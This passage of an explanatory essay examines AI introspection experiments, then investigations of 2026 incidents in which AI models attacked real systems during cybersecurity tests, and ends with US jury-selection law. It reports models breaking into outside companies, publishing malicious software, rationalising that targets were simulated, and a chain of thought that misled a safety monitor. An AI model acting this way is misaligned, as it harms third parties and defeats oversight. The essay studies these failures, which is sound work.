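Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests access to a state that exists at the moment of the report. The method, concept injection, plants a known cause as the résumé and hint experiments do, but inside the network instead of in the text. Researchers first record the network's activations when someone asks about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its average activations when someone asks about other things. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents bread. They then add it to the activations *h* at one layer while the model is doing something else:

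$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The text was the same with or without an injection, so a model couldn't infer the answer from it.

Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a correct report introspective:

- The description of the internal state is accurate.
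- It depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because its developers trained it to say so fails this test.
- The influence runs inside the network and not through the model's own earlier words. A model that keeps mentioning bread, rereads its answer and concludes that it must be thinking about bread fails this one.
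- The model has registered something about the state before putting it into words. Saying "bread" under an impulse to say "bread" isn't enough.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. The yes-or-no question tests it indirectly, because an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead a model to answer "yes, I detect something". A model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept.

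Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the 2025 tests, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so they weren't simply biasing it toward yes.

Most trials failed. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections made it talk about the concept without detecting anything unusual, or produce garbled text. Even the successful reports contained claims that nobody could check, such as that a thought felt unnaturally intense. Lindsey warns that these details may be confabulated, so one accurate statement in a report doesn't guarantee that the rest is accurate.

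### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey used the same method to study how a model tells its own words from words that someone else has inserted. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

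Then the researchers injected the concept of bread into the activations at the earlier sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own and made up an explanation of why it had come to mind. In one case it confidently gave a plausible explanation, but with "bread" it began to give one and then backed away. Injecting a concept that didn't match the inserted word had less effect, and injecting the matching one after the reply had no effect.

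This resembles choice blindness in that the model defends an answer it never gave. But people usually accepted the wrong photograph without any intervention in their brains, while the model rejected the inserted word by default and accepted it only after researchers altered its stored activations. That alteration is closer to planting a false memory of having wanted the other photograph. The inserted words were also more obviously out of place than a second attractive face, so a fairer comparison would insert an answer the model might plausibly have given.

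In Vogel's cursor experiment, people made the opposite mistake and disowned a choice they had made. In both cases, the sense of having done something seems to depend partly on whether the result matches an earlier signal, and experimenters can cause either mistake by disturbing that signal. A brain and a network make the comparison in different ways.

Lindsey interprets the result as the model consulting its earlier "intentions", but the model may not have consulted any. The injection could have changed how the network represented the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response, and the model could then have judged afresh whether it would have said the word. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between these two. On either reading, the model's answer depended on internal values that don't appear in the transcript.

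### Noticing something without knowing what

Several studies in 2026 examined what a model detects when it reports an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%. They named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

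Of the 4,733 times that Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, injecting "justice" should lead to guesses such as "law". Instead, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant words.

Other evidence separates detecting an injection from naming it. Setting the model's earlier reply to the concept word helped it name the concept more than it helped it notice the injection. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it named the concept correctly much less often. This suggests that the model often named the right concept only because the injection was still pushing it to say the word.

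Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people have a real signal and then make up an explanation of it. The split-brain patient TJ, who blamed her vision when she couldn't arrange a set of blocks, may be an example.

A single "yes" from a model like Qwen is weak evidence that it has detected an injection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it still reported real injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects something.

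The gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it varies by model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported the presence of 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3% of them, fewer than it mentioned when the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B detected and named the concept in 34.7% of trials without mistaking it for something in the picture.

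How well a model identifies an injected concept also depends on the concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model identified an injection of "programming" 99.7% of the time, but it also tended to guess "programming" when researchers had injected something else. It identified "love" only 38.9% of the time, though it guessed "love" about eight times as often when that concept had been injected as when it hadn't. It hardly ever identified "bread". *Latent Introspection* presents these results as evidence that detection carries information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes its own word more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything, and that this kind of design doesn't clearly separate that effect from recognition.

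### Is noticing an anomaly introspection?

Singh and colleagues accept that models detect injections but question whether they recognise them as injections. In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which the text pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is odd without being able to tell whether an injection or the text caused it.

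They also argue, more broadly, that evidence of introspection must show that the model represents its own states as states. Every task a network performs uses its activations, but nobody says that a model introspects when it judges whether a film review is positive. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain value gets too high would often be right, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in this sense.

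Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. The texts in one experiment described actions such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted some of the labels as well as the models did, or better. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the texts, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. An outside observer with the same information could have done as well, so these experiments give no evidence that the models have access to their own internal processes.

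*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage mechanism. Components in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other components that make the model answer "no" by default. Naming the concept relies on largely separate machinery in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection but misidentify the concept.

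The mechanism comes from the later stages of training, though none of that training was about introspection. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought roughly 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to detect injected thoughts appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate good answers.

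Training can also hide the ability, because developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or inner states. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one small trained component raised detection of concepts outside its training data by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald likewise found that when their models denied noticing an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" far more strongly than usual, and later layers suppressed it. So a model's statement that it notices nothing unusual may partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

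In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that models couldn't solve just by detecting that something was unusual. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token, so the model couldn't use its own words as evidence. Three small open models picked the right position between 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten positions. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that were easiest for each model, and Llama 3.1 8B named a position in about 37% of the runs with no injection.

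They found one group of attention heads that influences whether the model reports anything and another that helps select the position. When they redirected the second group to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly inside the network counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so it isn't a rival explanation to introspection.

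The remaining dispute with Singh and colleagues is largely about terminology. The position task shows that some reports identify where a disturbance occurred, as well as that something is odd. It doesn't meet the demand that a model represent its states as its own. An overseer can leave that question open, because a method that detects disturbances is useful whatever philosophers call it. But locating a disturbance still doesn't give the reason for a decision.

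### Asking can change the state

Even a report that reflects an internal state may reflect the state at the wrong moment. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models hold 100 conversations each and rate their own states, such as interest, from 0 to 9. To check the ratings, they trained probes, simple formulas that estimate such a state from the model's activations. They applied the probes before the rating question and again just as the model began its answer.

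The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Where there was a clear link, the earlier state explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings and the later state 13.6%. Both the question and a neutral one about the length of the last reply shifted the measured state considerably. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

These were ratings of mood-like states, not reasons, and the probes may not capture everything a rating draws on. The finding still matters for later explanations, because a question like "why did you reject her?" becomes part of the input, and the network computes its answer in a state that includes it. Explaining a preference can shift it in people too, as happened when Taya's participants explained their real choices.

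### From noticing a change to explaining a decision

No injection study asked a model why it had made a decision. An injected concept is also a strange and fairly strong disturbance, which is probably why a mechanism for detecting anomalies can detect it. If a model has learned a bias against certain surnames from its training data, that bias is part of its normal processing, so there may be no anomaly to detect.

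Two other experiments come closer to the surname case, and both had discouraging results. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same task, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage over another model in predicting what would change its answers.

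Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. This is like asking what would have had to be different for the rejected applicant to get an interview. The models usually changed the decision, but with far larger edits than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little to alter the decision. An applicant who followed such advice could close the gap in her record and still be rejected.

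These results don't justify Sarkar's general claim that a model's explanation can't reflect the process behind its answer. Injected concepts affect what models report about themselves without passing through the text, and the 32-billion-parameter model learned to describe its own trained preferences accurately. So whether a self-explanation deserves weight depends on the model, its training and the kind of fact it reports. A model trained as Atkinson and colleagues describe might give a fair account of how much it generally values experience over qualifications, but that would not make it reliable about whether a surname tipped a particular decision towards rejection.

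## Investigations of real incidents involving AI agents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent said it had panicked and that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. The next month, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. When users asked Grok why, some of its replies blamed its remarks about Gaza and others blamed a technical fault. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, called the suspension a "dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason.

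Grok was explaining a decision that X had made, so it had no special information about that decision. Replit's agent was wrong about its own tools, which Lemkin could check by using them, but he had no way to check its self-explanation that it had panicked. In 2026, Anthropic had to judge a self-explanation with much more at stake. Its models had broken into strangers' computer systems and had written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated.

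### Anthropic's first account

Developers test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden text. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported three incidents found in a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

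The incidents involved three models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then argued that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic criticised how far the model had gone, but accepted that it believed the registry was part of the exercise. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the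 research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

### The September reversal

In September, Anthropic withdrew this account. It said it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

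The July account was easy to accept because the prompts had included what the models later said they believed. Similarly, a false reason for rejecting an applicant is easy to accept when the applicant has a real employment gap.

Reruns also weakened the encouraging part of the July account. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The company's identity did contribute, since the rate fell to zero when researchers substituted a fictitious name. But the original run was probably lucky, and nobody could have learned that from the model's explanation of why it stopped.

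### Four methods of inquiry

Anthropic used four methods in its September assessment and gave limits for each.

| Method | What the investigators did | Limits the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Compared the model's actions with the reasoning it wrote before them | Models don't write down everything they are thinking |
| Asking follow-up questions | Cut the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and had the model answer | The wording affects the answers, which may also be biased |
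| Resampling with edited evidence | Changed something in the transcript and ran the model again from there | The edits and simulated responses don't perfectly match the original setting, and earlier harmful actions in the transcript may encourage more |
| Reading activations | Used two tools to translate the network's activations into words | One tool can confabulate, and the other gives only scores for single words |

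The follow-up answers are later accounts. The original run did not include these questions, so the investigators could ask a hundred of them at the same point in the run without any one affecting the next. Nobody can do that with a human witness, whose first answer may change the second.

Chains of thought and follow-up answers are useful only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Resampling and activation readings don't depend on this. Anthropic still says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Caution about new tools is reasonable, but the ranking is odd after the July mistake. Changing the evidence and checking whether the action changes is a more direct test of what caused the action than reading what the model wrote.

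Other language models classified most of the results, and the investigators couldn't check every classification by hand, so they are more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each result that the model's actions had returned during the incident to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only three results, or about 1%, as signs of a real system. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

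The separate instances had to answer the question and the original didn't, but this explains little of the gap, because the original almost always chose "simulated" when it did take a position. A more serious explanation is that the original's instructions said it had no internet access, while the separate instances saw no such statement. Given that statement, the original could reasonably dismiss some signs that its environment was real, though perhaps not those that a simulation would be unlikely to produce.

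The comparison therefore shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, but that its context kept it from doing so. It can't separate the effect of the misleading instructions from that of a tendency to favour whatever let the task continue.

The research model showed a smaller gap. Separate instances judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself, in its reasoning during a period when it was actively testing whether it was in a simulation, judged 31% to be real. When the investigators replayed that period, the model repeated its mistake, concluding 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

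### Answers that depended on the question

The investigators also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan to publish the software, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and to near zero when the model published the software, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout.

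This resembles the choice-supportive bias that other models have shown. But the rate also jumped to about 40%, with no outside change, after a compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so the model can continue. An investigator who asked only once could have received nearly any answer, depending on when they asked.

The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time on average, and 27% of the time when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. A simpler explanation may be that the wording suggested the questioner expected a confession.

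The model's answers were least convincing when the investigators challenged them. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that the target was real, then called that a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

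Models often defer to users who challenge them, as Wu's did when told that the answer they had rejected was better. Deference can't easily explain the model's retreat here, because the question pushed it towards stopping and it usually moved the other way, changing its belief to fit its action.

### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it thought its targets were simulations, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. With signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. In one run, it wrote that it might be dealing with the real registry and was "proceeding regardless".

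The model's behaviour changed only when the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to do so. Its view of its situation therefore did affect its behaviour, but only near certainty stopped it. A hunter who fires at movement in a bush may sincerely think it is a deer. He would hold fire if someone told him a person was there, but his belief still doesn't explain why he fired without checking.

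Opus 4.7 did better on the same kind of test, because its conduct depended on the reason it gave, as a faithful explanation requires. In 89% of its answers about the target, it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. Adding a record of a long-established business barely changed how often it acted against the company (about 69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

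The reason was still a bad one. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Before being asked, it had questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

Based on resampling, Anthropic also suspects that Mythos 5 continued partly because it was already doing so, an influence that an explanation about simulations leaves out. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the model's task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

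### Activation readings and their own confabulation

The investigators read activations mainly with a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to convert an activation into a paragraph of ordinary language and then recover the activation from that paragraph. Their second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps".

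Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated while taking 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens found words of doubt slightly more often in sentences describing the environment as simulated than in comparable sentences (11.6% of positions versus 8.2%).

In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers that denied any harm (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, in one case as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may only describe the text. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task.

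Natural language autoencoders can also confabulate, describing things that the activations don't contain. An investigator who uses one because the model's own account is unreliable gets another fluent account that might also be ungrounded. The team generated five descriptions of each answer and counted only signals that appeared in at least three, which filters out random errors but not consistent ones. They also gave more weight to findings on which both tools agreed.

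Even an accurate reading would leave doubt, because a network processing a genuine security certificate may well represent "genuine certificate" while also concluding that a thorough simulation would include one. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive by themselves and says they only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

### Confabulation, bias or something less sincere

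Mythos 5's account was false and poorly grounded, so whether it was confabulation depends on whether the model was sincere. Several facts suggest that it was. The model made the claim throughout its chain of thought, without being asked. It never tried to conceal what it had done, and the investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. The error is also partly understandable, because many of developers' training tasks really are simulations. A model that has often been right to call a task a simulation may assume the same whenever it is unsure.

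The extra admissions in private, the contradictory answers and the signs of doubt in the activations are evidence for the other side. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That assumes the model had a settled belief, but its answers varied so much with timing and wording that it may not have had one.

Mythos 5 doesn't meet the modest standard of sincerity, which requires consistent answers and no signs of insincerity, though each such sign is weak. The evidence doesn't show that it was lying, but we can't assume it was sincere.

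"Biased reasoning" has better support, partly because it is a more limited claim. It means that the model read the evidence in a way that favoured its task, whether or not it was aware of this. The nearest human case is Bortolotti's hiring director, who won't accept that implicit bias affects her. Like her, Mythos 5 had the relevant information and didn't use it. The model's tendency to complete tasks plays the same role as the director's need to protect her self-image, and nothing in the experiments requires the model to have a self-image.

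The research model admitted fault more readily. When the investigators suggested that it had explained away inconvenient results, it conceded bias at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. Their question had already named the bias, however, so these admissions may not reflect insight. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also found that when models learned of their errors, fluent self-criticism was not a reliable sign of good judgement.

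Anthropic also found that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, admitted the bias nearly every time when they read the incident transcripts as if they had written them. Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript about 23% of the time. The newer models gave the better diagnosis even though they had no privileged access to the original run. They had taken none of the actions, so they could only have been judging the text.

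### An explanation that misled the monitor

Whether or not the explanation was sincere, it could have kept a safeguard from working. Anthropic tested whether a monitor, a separate model that reviews transcripts for dangerous conduct, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the chain of thought led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

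Hiding a model's reasoning from its overseer does not always solve the problem. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model's reasoning identified the harm. An overseer who never reads the reasoning would avoid its excuses but also miss any admissions of harm.

### How the UK institute looked for a motive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given models internet access for its cybersecurity tests, and it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test.

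The institute was more careful than Anthropic had been in its first account. In August, the institute's researchers said they were not yet sure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a fuller answer in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started with the summary that compaction produces, removed misleading words such as "persona", and then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. With each version of the summary, they either let the model resume its task, while another model simulated the responses, or asked the original model about the maintainer.

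With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

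The institute inferred a motive from the pattern of the model's mistakes. It listed 15 kinds of argument that it judged clearly invalid and looked for them in models' answers. Models often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was artificial, although many human developers keep such files. Models also argued that a proper exercise would never require attacking an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that the attack was required. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same developer, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

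Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning" to complete its task. The one-sidedness of its reasoning is good evidence of bias, but the maintainer was real in every case, and the researchers were looking for arguments that had led models astray. A stronger test would include simulated people whom the model could use only if they were real. If the model then found bad reasons to call them real, the motive would be much clearer, because a model that merely overestimates how often it is in a simulation would tend to call people simulated in both cases.

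The institute also ran 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider 60% of the time. When it held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, while the reasoning of several other models was about scope or harm. This difference matters for predicting what Mythos 5 would do without those obstacles, but it is based on the models' stated reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on models' own words and that it is unclear how to verify them.

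The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's chain of thought in only 2% of these runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified such a test 45% of the time. An investigator who had only the later answers might have thought that this suspicion guided the model's behaviour, even though the question may have prompted the suspicion.

### Looking for the cause in training

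As the developer, Anthropic could also examine how it had trained Mythos 5. It had built some training tasks in which a real obstacle blocks the solution and the model is rewarded only for giving up, but it left them out of the released version's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. In its September assessment, Anthropic compared the released model with a version trained on a broader set of such tasks, starting from the same point midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe bias, the version with broader training averaged 2.8 and the released model scored 4.1.

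This experiment is better evidence than any answer the model could give about its motives, because the investigators changed a possible cause and measured the effect. It shows that training of this kind can reduce biased reasoning, but not what caused the bias originally. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

The two inquiries suggest different answers to whether training rewarded biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic did, and found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The rate didn't rise during training, which is evidence against training having directly rewarded the habit. The company found no single root cause.

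Anthropic also tried the approach on a simplified copy of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Training of that kind can therefore produce such conduct, but determining whether it did so in OpenAI's models requires evidence from OpenAI's own runs. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published a brief outside investigation of how the agents in the OpenAI incident behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

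### Few cases and interested investigators

Anthropic based its conclusions on seven runs in four incidents, including one with an early version of Opus 4.6 that the July search had missed. It studied only three of the incidents in depth, and each involved a different model. The wider group of incidents also varies. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together cases with different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had accidental connections, and AISI enabled access on purpose. Researchers can establish how a model behaves at a given point in a transcript by rerunning it thousands of times, but this doesn't add to the number of incidents.

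Another difficulty with the replications is that they are simulations, so a model's statement that it is in one is true. Anthropic's newer models may also have improved less than they appear to, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that these models more often recognise alignment tests and could be behaving better for that reason.

Anthropic was investigating its own product, and a finding of honest error would have suited it better than its September finding. Its account is more credible because it reversed itself in public and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. But Anthropic chose which questions to ask and which tools to use, and outsiders can't repeat the work on activations or training. AISI was examining a failure in its own tests and shared findings with Anthropic throughout, so the two inquiries are not fully independent.

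In September, Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR appears not to have published a report on these incidents by early December 2026. In October it published a narrower piece, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that section using only the Risk Report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

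## Legal duties to give reasons and keep records

Anthropic's investigators could test Mythos 5's explanation by rerunning the model thousands of times, but a judge who wants to know why a lawyer dismissed a juror has only a single decision and the lawyer's stated reason. Courts have struggled with this problem for decades, and some no longer try to determine whether the lawyer is sincere.

### Batson and the sincere lawyer

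Lawyers in US trials can use peremptory challenges, or strikes, to remove some prospective jurors without having to give a reason. The main limit on strikes comes from the US Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Batson v. Kentucky*. James Batson, a Black man, had appealed after a prosecutor struck all four Black people in the jury pool and an all-white jury convicted him.

The Court set up a three-step procedure. First, whoever objects to a strike points to facts that suggest discrimination. The lawyer who made the strike then offers a neutral explanation related to the case. The US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that this explanation can be weaker than the grounds for removing a juror for cause. Finally, the judge decides whether the lawyer discriminated on purpose.

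A prosecutor can't answer the objection just by saying he acted in good faith. But the last step still depends on whether his race-neutral reason is genuine, and judges often settle that by deciding whether they believe him. Suppose a prosecutor strikes a Black teacher from the jury and says that she seemed distant. The judge may notice if he is lying. But if her race made him see her that way without his realising it, the judge would be right to find him honest, even though race influenced the strike.

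Justice Thurgood Marshall raised this problem in his *Batson* concurrence. He warned that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" but not a white juror who behaved the same way. vLex's *Batson v. Kentucky 476 U.S. 79 (1986)* reports that Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory challenges and notes that the procedure leaves much to the trial judge's discretion.

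Judges have better evidence than a lawyer's manner. They can compare the jurors he struck with those he accepted, and look at his record. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the prosecution had struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck over six trials of the same man. Such patterns can expose a bias whether or not the lawyer knows about it. But a judge applying *Batson* uses them to infer a purpose, and to uphold the objection, the judge has to accuse the lawyer of deliberate discrimination.

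It can also take decades. *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection* (Clarke, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court found purposeful discrimination 35 years after the sentence.

### Neutral reasons for biased strikes

US lawyers are not allowed to strike potential jurors because of their gender. In *Bias in jury selection* (Norton, Sommers and Brauner, 2007), participants acted as a lawyer choosing jurors. The jurors' gender influenced whom participants struck, but participants justified their choices by citing other facts about the jurors.

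Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton published a similar experiment on race the same year. College students, law students and practising lawyers played the prosecutor in a case against a Black defendant and chose which of two prospective jurors to remove with their last strike. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an executive who distrusted statistics. The researchers varied which one was Black.

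Participants struck either man more often when he was Black, and they rarely mentioned race. They tended to stress the journalist's articles about the police when the journalist was Black, and the executive's doubts about statistics when the executive was Black. A prosecutor could sensibly give either reason, so a judge would have had little ground to reject it.

As in the stocking study, nobody can say which participants gave a false reason. Some may also have known that race or gender influenced them and hidden it because the law forbids strikes on those grounds. The experiments therefore show that people can give neutral reasons for biased strikes, but not how many participants were confabulating.

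Real trials show a similar pattern of strikes. Kennard's *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges* cites several studies as evidence that prosecutors strike Black prospective jurors at higher rates than white ones. But outside an experiment, the two groups may also differ in what they tell the court, so the rates alone don't prove that race was the cause.

### Washington drops the search for intent

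In *State v. Saintcalle* (2013), the Washington Supreme Court concluded that its *Batson* procedures "must change" to recognise "more prevalent forms of discrimination" (quoted in training slides from the National Association of Women Judges). The court adopted General Rule 37 in April 2018.

Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection* still requires a lawyer who strikes a juror to give reasons if someone objects. But the judge must refuse the strike if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor in it, even without finding purposeful discrimination. The rule defines this observer as someone aware that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have unfairly excluded jurors in Washington. The rule doesn't cover gender, so it would not have applied to the strikes in the experiment by Norton and colleagues.

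Most of the evidence that the rule tells judges to consider is behaviour that other people can check. Judges look at whether the lawyer questioned this juror more than the others, never asked about the supposed concern, or accepted jurors who gave similar answers. Comparing jurors this way resembles sending out two versions of a résumé, except that two jurors who gave the same answer about the police may differ in many other ways.

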